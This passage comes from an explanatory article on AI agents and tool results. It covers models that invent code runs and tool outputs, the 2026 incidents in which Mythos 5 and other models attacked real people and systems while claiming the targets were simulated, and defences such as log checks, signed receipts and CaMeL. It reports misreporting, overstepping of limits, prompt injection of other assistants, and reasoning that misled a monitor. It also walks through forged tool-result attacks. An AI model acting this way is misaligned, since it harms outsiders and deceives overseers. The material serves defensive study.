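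### Why a correct prediction is not a run

CRUXEval and its successors give the model everything that determines the output. But the model can only guess the row count, however well it understands the code, because the rows are in a file it hasn't read. It also has to guess any output that depends on a clock, a website or a random number.

Running a program can also change files, which predicting its output doesn't do. If a user asks the model to run a script that deletes duplicate orders and the model only predicts the script's closing message, even perfectly, the duplicates stay in the file.

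Even when only the output matters, running the code tests the model's interpretation of it. If the model misinterprets a command as skipping the header line, it will make the same mistake when it predicts the output, and the prediction will seem to confirm that the code works. Running the code would give a number that is one too high, which somebody might notice.

Small error rates also compound. If a model predicts each short run correctly 93% of the time and its errors are independent, an agent that needs ten correct results and predicts them all has about a 48% chance (0.93¹⁰) of getting every one right.

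### The laptop that o3 did not have

In April 2025, the research organization Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 without a tool for running code. In 71 transcripts, the model falsely claimed to have run code on a laptop. According to a passage from Transluce's report quoted in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025), o3 often made up actions and defended them elaborately when the user challenged it.

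When a model falsely claims to have run code on a laptop, imitation seems a more plausible explanation than a calculated lie, though this is conjecture. People who post code online often mention running it on their own machines, and a person asked how they got a number could truthfully give that answer. A model that has lost its earlier reasoning has no record of how it produced the number, so it may give the explanation a programmer would.

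The count of 71 transcripts doesn't show how often the behavior occurred. OpenAI released o3 with tools for running Python and browsing the web, so the released model could truthfully claim to have run code, though still not on a laptop.

### When the tool runs and returns nothing useful

Even if a harness always runs the call, the model may not get an answer. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 requests, each for a single value from a fictional company system, such as an account balance or a stock level. They forced the model to call the right tool, which returned something unusable on the first call and on every retry.

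They counted two kinds of response as dishonest. A fabrication gives a value without a warning, and an unfaithful refusal withholds the value but makes up a reason, such as a policy against sharing balances. With N_F fabrications and N_U unfaithful refusals in N trials, the dishonest rate is

DR = (N_F + N_U) / N.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the main model, the rate was 14.10%. This rate covers only the 688 requests that matched the tool's stated purpose, because on the other 336 the model could truthfully refuse by saying that the tool didn't provide the value. Nearly all of the dishonest responses were fabrications.

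The rate depended heavily on how the tool failed.

| What the tool returned | Status it reported | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Garbled characters | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated or expired data | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the requested field | ok | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
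| A timeout | error | 0.0% |

When the tool reported an error, the model passed that on every time. The model went wrong when the status was "ok" and it had to work out that the data was useless. Tool developers can act on this by making their tools report an error whenever they have no valid value to return.

Sethi and colleagues' 14.10% fabrication rate includes both invented numbers and garbled characters repeated as the balance. A user would probably notice the garbled characters, but a made-up balance of $4,182.30 looks fine.

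The researchers then added an instruction to the prompt requiring the model to write a line, before answering, stating whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed. Dishonest responses fell from 97 to 6, a rate of 0.87%. Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a failure status to report, lowered the rate only to 6.54%. The researchers conclude that the model needed a permitted alternative to answering. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

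I would be cautious about the size of that improvement.

The instruction also listed several of the failures in the benchmark, such as redacted and unreadable values, so the list may account for part of the effect. Because every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, the experiment can't show whether the status line also leads models to reject good results. The status line also wouldn't help much against a plausible but false row count, since a model that believes the number would report success.

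There is less evidence for models other than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three other models fabricated 6 to 17 points more often when the prompt told them to base the answer on the tool's value than when the prompt was neutral. The judge that labeled the responses came from the same model family as the main model, and one person checked a sample of 30 labels.

### What the reader of a chat can see

A user usually sees only the finished reply. O'Brien and colleagues studied what happens when users expect an assistant to have abilities it lacks, using public conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a chatbot that had no tools. The researchers used language models to screen 11,429 conversations involving Python, then read the likely cases. They found 84 in which a user asked the chatbot to run code or give its literal output.

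The chatbot stated a limitation in 35.7% of those conversations. This is a low estimate, because the researchers searched for set phrases such as "I cannot". In others, it made up output and presented it as the result of running the code. One user gave it eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The chatbot wrote a script and an "Output" block with two combinations. Both added up to 389, but they included 6 and 14, which weren't on the list.

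Another user asked the chatbot to call a random function to choose moves in a game like chess, and it reported that the function had returned a 3. It said that its numbers were "purely hypothetical examples" only after the user pressed it several turns later. Because 3 is a plausible random number between 1 and 8, the user could not have told from the first reply that no function had run.

Correct answers can mislead users too. A chatbot will often correctly predict the output of a few lines of beginner's Python, and a user who tests it on such examples may conclude that it runs code. In the sample, 10% of users who asked for code to be run did so again in another conversation, but no user who asked for images or other non-text output did. The chatbot stated a limitation in 62.9% of the conversations with non-text requests. Seeing it fail may have corrected the misunderstanding, or users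 who got nothing may have stopped using the chatbot.

These logs don't show what users believed, and some users were probably testing the chatbot. But people who evaluate agents for a study also have trouble recognizing made-up results. Gurram had three annotators judge 100 runs from the requests and answers, without the tools' records. On 18 runs, the annotators' majority verdict differed from the result of a program that checked those records. In eight of those runs, the agent had described a plausible result although no tool had run.

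A model can write "the file has 1,204 rows" after a real count, a correct guess or an invention that happens to be right. A checker can use the harness's log to see whether the model called a tool, and a signed receipt for each genuine call would let other software check this too. If the tool failed, the log still contains the call, so the checker also has to compare the value in the answer with the value the tool returned.

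### Invention without an attacker

Whether the model invents a tool result or an outsider forges one, the log has no record of a tool run that produced it, and the result can mislead a model that treats the text as evidence. The two cases need different defences because the text comes from different sources. Stop sequences apply only to the model's output, so they don't block a forged result in a customer's order. Safer tokenizers and escaping handle text from outsiders and don't prevent the model from making up a number in its own turn. Ranking instructions by source doesn't prevent this either, because an invented row count contains no instruction.

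The rates also measure different things. An attack success rate reflects somebody's effort to make the model fail, since an attacker can try many wordings and keep the best one. The rates that Gurram and Sethi and colleagues report come from ordinary requests, so a user can run into these failures when nobody is trying to cause them.

Confusing the two can make a bad agent look secure. In an earlier version of Gurram's analysis, Gemini-2.0-Flash seemed to reject 95% of the corrupted tool arguments. The later analysis showed that the model had run hardly any tools, so there were few arguments to corrupt, and that it had fabricated about half of its answers.

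An attacker could also exploit a model's tendency to fill gaps. Someone who can damage a tool's result, but can't choose what it contains, might make the row count unreadable while the status stays "ok". The model might then make up a false number, and a search of the tool results for injected text would find only a garbled field.

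## Real tool results taken for simulated ones

A model can also mistake a real tool result for a simulated one. It has some reason to be suspicious, because in many safety tests no tool runs and another model writes the results. But a model that believes its environment is fake may do things to real systems that it would otherwise refuse. In July 2026, a model tried to plant malicious code in a real person's software project while stating that the person was part of an exercise.

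### Tests in which a model plays the tools

Testing whether a model would attack a stranger's computer means giving it the opportunity, and with real tools it could do real damage. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, therefore simulated the tools in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026). They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a series of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a named target and retrieve a secret string. Whenever GPT-6 Astra wrote a command, a second model, usually Claude Opus 5, wrote what a computer might have printed.

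The researchers ran these experiments with Petri, a program that lets one model test another in invented situations. Every result was simulated, although it arrived in the slot for tool results with genuine role markers around it.

Simulation also lets researchers start a test at any point in a task. Souly and colleagues began most runs with a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed, so the model started late in a long task and they didn't have to run the early part.

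The second model has to invent a network and keep it consistent for up to 200 turns. It can't reliably predict a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint computed from a file, so the researchers gave it a program to compute hashes. They also told it to rewrite a result whenever the tested model remarked that something looked wrong. Petri can return the conversation to an earlier point, which removes the mistake and the tested model's remark about it.

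### How models recognize a simulation

Some cues are genuine errors in the simulation. GPT-6 Astra found that the code for a simulated CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots) compared two values that could never be equal. In *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents trade honesty against confidentiality and finishing the task, the usual giveaway was a clock that moved forward with each tool call. Anthropic's example is messages from supposed people that read as if a language model wrote them.

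Other cues that models cite do not exist. GPT-6 Astra claimed that a hash was synthetic because it had 63 characters instead of 64, but Souly and colleagues counted 64. Models can also overlook cues that a person would notice at once. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on robot control with camera images that were not photorealistic, yet the models rarely remarked that their environment was simulated.

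A model has simulation awareness when it identifies its environment as simulated, and evaluation awareness when it suspects that someone is testing it. It can have the first without the second, and *Trilemma* labels them separately. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) explains that they can also bias a safety test in opposite directions. A model that believes its victims are fictional may attack more readily than it would in reality, while one that suspects a test of its conduct may behave better than usual.

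*SayDo* has some evidence for the second effect. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected an evaluation in its reasoning, and in 39% of the rest. In one episode, though, a model described the environment as a simulated evaluation and considered that refusing might be correct, then guessed that the evaluation called for a hazardous pour and went ahead with it.

Järviniemi and colleagues, also at AISI, ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and how often its reasoning included a statement that the tool results were fabricated.

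| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Among the three OpenAI models, those that attacked more often also stated more often that their tool results were fabricated. Souly and colleagues think that simulation awareness may have caused some of GPT-6 Astra's attacks, but they can't say how many. Simulation awareness can't explain all the models' attacks, because Mythos 5 attacked most often but rarely stated that its tool results were fabricated.

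A tool can return a genuine result from a fake website. If a challenge includes an imitation of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a real command can contact the imitation and return exactly what it sent. In more than half of their runs, most of the models considered whether such services were simulated. All except GPT-6 Astra said more often that the services were real than that they were simulated. The transcripts don't always show whether a model doubted the website or the tool.

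Opus 5 proposed that it could tell real tool results from simulated ones by working out whether a website's security certificate was mathematically valid. This helps only if the model does the mathematics itself, because any program it calls could also be simulated and report that the certificate was valid without checking it.

### Carrying the doubt over to real tools

Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where models do ordinary work for the company's staff. Although this share is small, it means that a model's claim to be in a simulation is not strong evidence by itself that it is in one.

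A rule that works well in simulations can fail badly with real tools. Let s be the share of sessions that are simulated, a the probability that some cue appears in a simulated session, and b the probability that it appears in a real one. Then

P(simulated | cue) = s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b).

Suppose, as an invented example, that odd timestamps appear in 20% of simulated sessions and 2% of real ones. If half of a model's training sessions are simulated, a training session with an odd timestamp is 91% likely to be simulated. If only 1% of its sessions after release are simulated, a session with an odd timestamp is 9% likely to be simulated. A model that keeps relying on the 91% estimate after release will often mistake real tools for fake ones.

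Some training tasks use fake websites, and training changes a model in a way that testing does not. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation while treating reckless, dishonest or destructive behavior as acceptable. Most of these episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, and flaws in some tasks had made the intended solution unavailable. Training of this kind could teach a model to dismiss real consequences later. This remains a hypothesis, because Anthropic looked into Mythos 5's later behavior and found no definitive cause.

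### The July incident

The AISI tests that went wrong used real tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had access to the open internet, and the institute had disabled some safety filters to measure what the models could do. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes on his blog, covers 122 attempts at two challenges between July 25 and 28, 2026. It reports 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. These attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm from them.

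In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target might use. It submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It also tried a prompt injection on other AI coding assistants. The maintainer had nothing to do with the challenge, but Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas".

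Järviniemi and colleagues investigated this case in November 2026 by returning the model to the moment before it submitted the code. Agents on long tasks periodically compress their transcript into a summary and continue from there, which is called compaction. The researchers produced such a summary from the incident's transcript and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then applied up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. One edit stated that the attack would have consequences for real people.

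In some runs, the model resumed the task from an edited summary for up to 50 turns, with another model simulating the tools. In others, it was given an edited summary and asked a direct question, such as whether continuing would harm a real person. Each tested model resumed the task 25 times for each even number of edits from 0 to 16, for a total of 225 runs.

With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 edits it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. Continuing the attack here includes preparing, attempting or completing one.

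Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued even though they answered, when asked, that real people would be harmed. The exception, Opus 5.5, did not attack, possibly because its reasoning more often included suspicions that its alignment was being tested. The gap between answers and actions depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but slight or absent for the rest.

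The answers and the actions came from separate runs that began with the same summary, so the experiment doesn't show a model admitting the harm and then causing it. The question may have led the model to consider something it ignored while working on the task. That would fit AISI's finding that the models reasoned explicitly about harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked.

### A mistake or an excuse

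Mythos 5 may have sincerely believed that everything was simulated, or that claim may have been a convenient justification for an attack that would help it finish the task. Järviniemi and colleagues favor the second reading, which they call "motivated reasoning".

Their main evidence is the poor quality of the model's arguments. They listed 15 kinds of invalid justification that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project as evidence that the maintainer was a bot, though human programmers use such files too. In 34%, it argued that the challenge had to be solvable, which assumes that the attack was the intended solution. Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than any other model in the comparison, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so lack of ability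 doesn't explain them.

Every invalid justification supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is suggestive, but the maintainer was real, so reviewers may have been slower to notice bad arguments for the correct conclusion.

The timing of the claims is harder to explain as an honest mistake. As Mythos 5 continued its attack, it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers asked Opus 5 whether the tool results in those 25 runs connected the maintainer to the exercise. It found evidence against a connection in 18 runs, no evidence either way in 6, and evidence for a connection in 1.

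The resumed runs were simulated, so Mythos 5 would have had a good reason to call the maintainer fictional if it noticed this. But it considered whether its tools were simulated in only 9% of these runs. GPT-6 Astra raised the possibility so often that AISI left it out of the main comparison.

AISI also acknowledges that its evidence comes from hacking challenges and depends heavily on models' reasoning and answers, which nobody can fully verify. The institute suspects that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its tasks, but it doesn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to check.

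### Anthropic changes its explanation

Anthropic had already disclosed similar incidents with its own models on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Three Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during hacking challenges. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Early in that run, the model reasoned that doing so on the real internet would be a real attack, but it then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

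Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mostly to operational failure. It thought the models had acted on a false belief that was arguably reasonable given the prompts. In September, after a longer analysis, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and that it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude said. By then it had found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

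To measure the bias, Anthropic showed each tool result from the Mythos 5 run to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labeled only 1% as signs of the real internet.

Some of that gap is reasonable, because the copies had not read a prompt saying that there was no internet access, and a sensible reader would give such a statement some weight. But a false prompt can't explain AISI's case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and AISI's system prompt did not say otherwise.

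When Mythos 5 conceded some chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1% or 2% when challenged, without new evidence.

Anthropic next inserted text into the transcripts and reran the models from that point. When a run lasted several turns, another model simulated the tools.

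| Model | Inserted text | Where it appeared | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the system was real | tool result | no significant change in actions |
| Mythos 5 | Plain statement that the system was on the public internet | tool result | no uploads by the original route |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder of which systems were in scope | user message just before the action | 90% stopped, against 0% without it |
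| Research model | Statement that the situation was real | its own reasoning | 100% stopped |
| Research model | Statement that the internet was simulated | its own reasoning | 0% stopped, against 5.5% without it |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice that access was not permitted | tool result | 23% acted against the target, against 69% without it |
| Opus 4.7 | Note prohibiting access | user message | 0% acted against the target |

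Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the technical signs made it more likely to say in its reasoning that the target might be real (88% of runs, up from about 11%), but the share of runs in which it acted stayed near 45%. This matches AISI's finding that answers changed while behavior did not. The plain statement did stop the upload, which is hard to reconcile with AISI's result that 16 edits were not enough.

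The placement of the text may explain the difference. The plain statement was in the latest tool result, whereas AISI's edits were spread through a long summary. Anthropic saw a similar effect with the scope reminder, which stopped 90% of runs when it came last but only 40% when three of the model's turns followed it. AISI's count also includes preparations, and in 22% of Anthropic's runs with the plain statement, the model still looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

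Together, the two investigations make it unlikely that an honest mistake fully explains Mythos 5's behavior, but they don't establish that the model knew its targets were real. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and found only weak hints of doubt in its internal states. Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. The research model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet, but stopped after it recognized a real company's name.

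### Injected claims that nothing is real

An attacker might try to cause this error on purpose. The stranger who can add an order to the user's file could write in one of the order's fields that the file is a test copy and that nothing done to it matters. Like a false row count, this claim contains no command for the model to resist. None of these studies tested such a claim from an outsider, so what follows is inference.

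The insertions show that statements about reality and permission can change what a model does, but the ones that worked in tool results made the models more careful. The statement that the internet was simulated went into the research model's own reasoning, where an outsider can't normally write. False signs of a simulation in tool results had no significant effect on Mythos 5's actions. The models in these experiments were already attacking or close to attacking, so the results can't show whether a false claim would make a well-behaved agent start an attack.

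Attackers may have more reason to try to convince newer models that a real environment is simulated. In a simulated hacking challenge, Anthropic found that Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31% of 150 runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. If this belief removes a restraint, an attacker would benefit from inducing it. But if the models use the belief only as an excuse, a false claim would help mainly when the harmful action also serves the user's task. For example, if a user has asked an agent to clean up the orders, the claim "this is a test copy" would give the agent a reason not to be careful.

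A false claim about permission might work better against a model like Opus 4.7. Inserting a record showing that its target was a years-old business hardly changed the model's behavior, but signs that it lacked authorization did change it. When GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to go outside its assigned targets, AISI's harness always sent the same automatic message, telling it to proceed using its best judgment. In ten scenarios that the researchers chose because they often led to attacks, the model treated this message as permission in 44% of runs.

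Telling a model that it is in a test could also backfire on the attacker, because the model may behave more cautiously if it suspects that its conduct is being tested.

If the claim works, it may also mislead software that monitors the agent. Anthropic ran one of its language-model monitors on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which described the environment as simulated, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. An agent that repeated an injected claim in its reasoning could mislead a monitor in the same way. Removing the reasoning would not be enough if the claim came from a tool result, because the monitor would still read it there.

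## What agents with real tools need before they act on a result

A model that accepts a false report does no damage until other software acts on what the model writes next. Suppose a shop's customer-service agent can look up orders, check a customer's identity and issue refunds. The system message requires an identity check before any refund. The check sends a code to the phone number on the account, and the customer has to type the code into the chat.

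A stranger opens a chat, gives the number of someone else's $180 order and asks for the refund to go to his own card. No identity check has run, but his message includes text formatted like a successful result from the identity tool.

### From a false result to a real payment

The harness adds the stranger's message to the conversation. The model looks for evidence that the customer has passed the check and finds the claimed output. If it accepts the output as true, it writes a call to the refund tool with the order number, the amount and the stranger's card.

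That call is genuine. The harness runs it, and the payment service receives a properly formatted request from an agent with permission to issue refunds. The service pays $180 and returns an accurate result. Every record from the refund call onward is correct, and the only sign of fraud in the log is the missing identity check before the payment.

The model has disobeyed nobody, because it applied the developer's rule to a false fact.

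Now suppose the payment service reads the identity service's log, L, before it pays. It issues the refund only if L contains a record r for which

r.result = passed, r.customer = owner(order), r.session = s, and t − r.time ≤ 10 minutes

where s is the current chat session and t is the current time. The service looks up the order's owner in the shop's database and gets the session from the harness, so the model supplies neither.

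Matching the customer stops the stranger from passing a check on his own account and then claiming someone else's refund, and matching the session stops him from using a check that the real customer has just passed in another chat. Nothing he types can create a record in L, so the service refuses to pay and returns an error. The model may still treat the forged result as true, but the payment no longer depends on that. If the agent then runs the real check, the code goes to the real customer's phone.

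In *From Recon to Free Flights*, Amit (2026) of the internet-security company Akamai describes the same weakness in a fictional AI travel agent. An attacker learns how the system formats a payment result, then types a fabricated one for a flight he has not paid for, along with a fake reply in which the agent acknowledges the payment. The agent books the flight. The booking tool requires a transaction number, but the flight server never looks it up in the payments database because its designers left that check to the agent.

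This illustration comes from Akamai, which sells a product for detecting such attacks, and it gives no success rate for any real model. Amit states that a model cannot distinguish its own earlier output from text that an attacker supplied, but the experiments on role markers don't support a claim that strong. His main recommendation, that the flight server check the transaction itself, doesn't depend on that claim because the check works even if the model is easily fooled.

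### Who keeps the conversation

In some applications, the user's browser stores the conversation and returns all of it with every new message, so the user can edit earlier messages. The stranger could add an identity check and its successful result as tool messages, and the chat template would give them genuine role markers.

The server can keep forged tool calls and results out of the conversation history by storing the history itself and accepting only the newest user message from the browser. The harness also gives each tool call an identifier and keeps a list of calls awaiting results. It accepts a result only if its identifier is on the list and it comes from the tool that was called. The model provider's rules for matching results to calls can't replace these checks, because the provider can't tell whether the developer's program copied both the call and its result from a browser.

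With these measures, the stranger can no longer write directly into the place reserved for tool results, but he can still type text in his own message that he claims is tool output. Safer tokenizers and escaping make that text harder to disguise as a separate turn. Even so, a model may accept a false record that arrives as plain text.

### Claims that outlast a conversation

Many agents save notes for later conversations. On Monday, the stranger could ask for no money and only persuade the agent to note that the customer has passed an identity check. On Tuesday, the harness would load that note into a new conversation, where the claim would appear in the agent's own records without the message it came from. Keeping the conversation on the server doesn't help, because the note was already false when the server stored it.

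The same thing can happen when one agent hands work to another. If the chat agent tells a payments agent that the customer's identity is verified, the payments agent may never see the chat in which the stranger made that claim. Amit notes that the fabricated payment in his scenario could also enter through a web page that a sub-agent reads while planning a trip.

A safer note would include the log entry ID for the identity check and the time the check expires. Before a later agent relies on the note, the harness looks up that entry. If the entry doesn't exist, the customer counts as unverified, regardless of the note's contents. A message between agents can include the same ID.

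Some claims have no log entry to look up. Someone might write in a note that a manager agreed by phone to waive the check, and the agent has no good way to decide whether the call took place. The shop can have managers record waivers in a system that the payment service reads, or it can refuse to pay on the basis of such notes.

### Calls to tools the agent was never given

The shop could try to avoid the problem by giving its chat agent no refund tool, but this works only if the harness rejects calls to tools the agent wasn't given. *The unauthorized tool call problem* (Czapla, 2026) describes a case in which software from the research company Answer.AI failed to reject such a call. Claude 4.5 called a function Czapla had not given it and made up the parameters. The software ran the function because one with that name existed elsewhere in the program, and a new note appeared in Czapla's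 document.

Czapla then reproduced the problem with Claude Opus 4.6, after switching off the protection that his company had since added. The model's only tool read web pages. According to the system message, tools imported in the user's code would become available. The user's message contained text that looked like an import of a restricted function. No import had run, but the model listed the function among its tools and called it when asked.

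This failure is hard to test for. The model declined to call the function when Czapla added an exclamation mark to the message, but made the call again when he also changed the name of the imported module. In another demonstration, Claude Sonnet had permission only to list issues on the code-sharing site GitHub, but it called a different function and obtained Czapla's email address. He also got unauthorized calls from Gemini and Grok models with more artificial prompts. He did not run enough trials to estimate a rate, and he reports that models refuse such requests nearly every time.

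The fix is to compare the name in each call with the list of tools for that conversation and reject any call whose name isn't on the list. Czapla describes the mistake of showing the model a short list but looking up its calls in a larger collection of functions. That collection could include a refund function the developer never meant the chat agent to use.

Providers can also restrict generation so that the model can produce only calls that fit the listed tools. Czapla found that OpenAI did this by default, but that Anthropic's version accepted at most 20 tools in early 2026. With 15 tools, it took a minute to prepare and doubled reply time. Restricted generation can also redirect a forbidden call instead of preventing it. For example, the model may write the call inside an argument to a permitted tool, which is harmless unless that tool runs the text it receives.

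Name validation doesn't correct a model that wrongly treats a tool as available. It also doesn't help once the refund tool is on the list, since the stranger's forged identity result leads to a call with a valid name.

### Signed receipts

The payment service may not be able to read the identity service's log, perhaps because another company runs it. A signed receipt can then carry the evidence. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes receipts as a way to check what an agent tells its user. Applied to the identity check, the method works like this:

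1. The model requests an identity check, and the harness runs it.
2. The harness creates a receipt with a unique identifier, the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. It also records the number of results and certain facts from the output, such as the customer's name.
3. The harness signs the receipt with a secret key and stores it.
4. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but never the key.
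5. The model writes its answer and labels each factual claim as a direct observation, an inference or another type of claim, with the identifier of the receipt that supports it.
6. A separate program looks up each receipt, checks its signature and compares the claim with the recorded facts. The user sees the answer with a rating of how well the receipts support it.

The signature is

σ = HMAC(K, id | tool | H(input) | H(output) | time)

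where K is the secret key, H is a hash function and the vertical bars join the fields together. HMAC is a standard way to combine a key with a message into a short code. Someone without the key can't feasibly compute the right code, and changing any of the fields changes the code.

If the stranger types a forged result with a made-up receipt identifier, the lookup finds nothing. If he copies a real identifier from a check on his own account, the input hash doesn't match the customer who owns the order.

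Basu states that changing the recorded number of results would invalidate the signature, but the printed formula includes neither that number nor the extracted facts. A developer should add both to the signed fields, or recompute them from the stored output after checking its hash.

Basu tested the method on 1,800 simulated agent answers in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a deliberately inserted error.

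| Inserted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Reference to a tool call that never ran | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had found something | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| Source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The method wrongly flagged 4% of the error-free answers and added about 12 milliseconds to each response. Basu gives the overall detection rate as 91%, which is inconsistent with the 87.2% average across the six types of error, since all six were equally common.

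A simple lookup should catch every reference to a receipt that doesn't exist. The 94.2% detection rate therefore suggests some errors come from matching the model's sentences to receipts, although Basu doesn't explain the misses. Models supplied the required labels in only about 85% to 92% of their answers.

The benchmark measures how well receipts catch a model's own false claims, and it includes no attackers who forge tool results. The refund is an easier case in one respect, because the payment service doesn't have to interpret the model's prose. The service needs one receipt for one fact and can refuse to pay without that receipt.

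Receipts for payments would need two changes to Basu's design. The check has to happen before the payment, whereas Basu's program runs after the model has written its answer. If two companies are involved, a public-key signature is also safer than HMAC, which uses the same key to create and check signatures, so anyone who can check one can also create one. With a public-key signature, the identity service can sign with a private key while the payment service holds only the key for checking.

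A valid receipt proves that a call happened and what it returned, but not that the returned content is true. If the stranger has stolen the customer's phone, he can type the right code, and the identity service will issue a valid receipt for a false conclusion. An attacker who controls the identity service can get a valid receipt for anything. Basu warns that an answer could carry the top rating, "Fully Verified", while repeating misinformation from a compromised tool. In the benchmark, where nobody was attacking the tools, 98.7% of claims with that rating were correct.

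### A separate check before an irreversible action

The shop can guard against a stolen phone by adding checks that don't depend on the phone. It could pay refunds only to the card used for the purchase, which would leave the stranger little reason to impersonate anyone. It could also email the account holder and hold the money for a day, or ask an employee to approve the payment. Amit recommends human confirmation, outside the agent's logic, for high-value actions.

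The employee needs to see the order and the identity record as they appear in the database, because an agent that has accepted the forged result will probably repeat it in its summary. An employee who reads only that summary has no more evidence than the agent had, and a second model that reads the same chat has a similar problem.

The payment software should run the check every time, whatever the model decides, because telling the model to verify tool results helped only modestly in most tests. The check was also unusually easy in Bronder's checking run.

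Separate checks delay honest customers, and employees who see hundreds of routine requests may start to approve them without looking. The shop could pay small refunds automatically and limit the total. If each automatic refund is at most $50 and each account can receive two per day, the shop can lose at most $100 a day through one account, even if the stranger has completely misled the model. He might have access to many accounts, so the shop also needs a limit across all accounts.

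### Permissions and data flow outside the model

The payment service enforces permissions that limit amounts and destinations. A more general approach also controls which information can influence an action. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced a system called CaMeL that takes this approach.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to process refund requests that arrive by email. In CaMeL, one model reads only the employee's request and writes a short program. The program opens an email, extracts the order number, runs an identity check on the order's owner and pays the refund if the check passes. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the order number. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it applies the developer's rules, such as a rule that the card number for a refund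 must come from the order database.

A forged identity result in an email doesn't affect the payment condition, because the program uses the value returned by the identity tool, and text from an email can't become that value. The email can still lead the second model to extract the wrong order number, which is why CaMeL also needs the developer's rules.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Someone has to write and maintain the rules, and users may tire of approving actions that the rules don't automatically permit. CaMeL also doesn't stop an email from making a summary false if the summary triggers no action.

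CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it protects poorly against the stranger in the chat, who is the user there. The first model writes the program from text that includes his claim that the identity check has succeeded, and it might leave the check out. If it does, the payment service's own rule still prevents the refund.

A simpler way to limit data flow is to divide the work between agents. Czapla cites Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for a system that reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker who controls the content can try to make the system send him the private data. The shop could let one agent read customers' emails without access to payment records and another handle payments without reading emails. Unauthorized tool calls can undo this division, because an agent that calls a function outside its list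 may regain the ability the developer removed.

Software outside the model can also fail. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that system-level controls become increasingly important as models gain broader access. But the company concluded from a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, which limits what a program can reach, to contain highly capable models. It now combines several layers of protection so that one failure is less likely to cause harm.

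Filters that look for injections add another layer of defense. VentureBeat reports that two of Meta's tools, a classifier and a program that audits the agent's behavior, together reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. But a filter that looks for malicious commands may miss a short, false statement that an identity check succeeded, because the statement contains no command.

### What training can contribute

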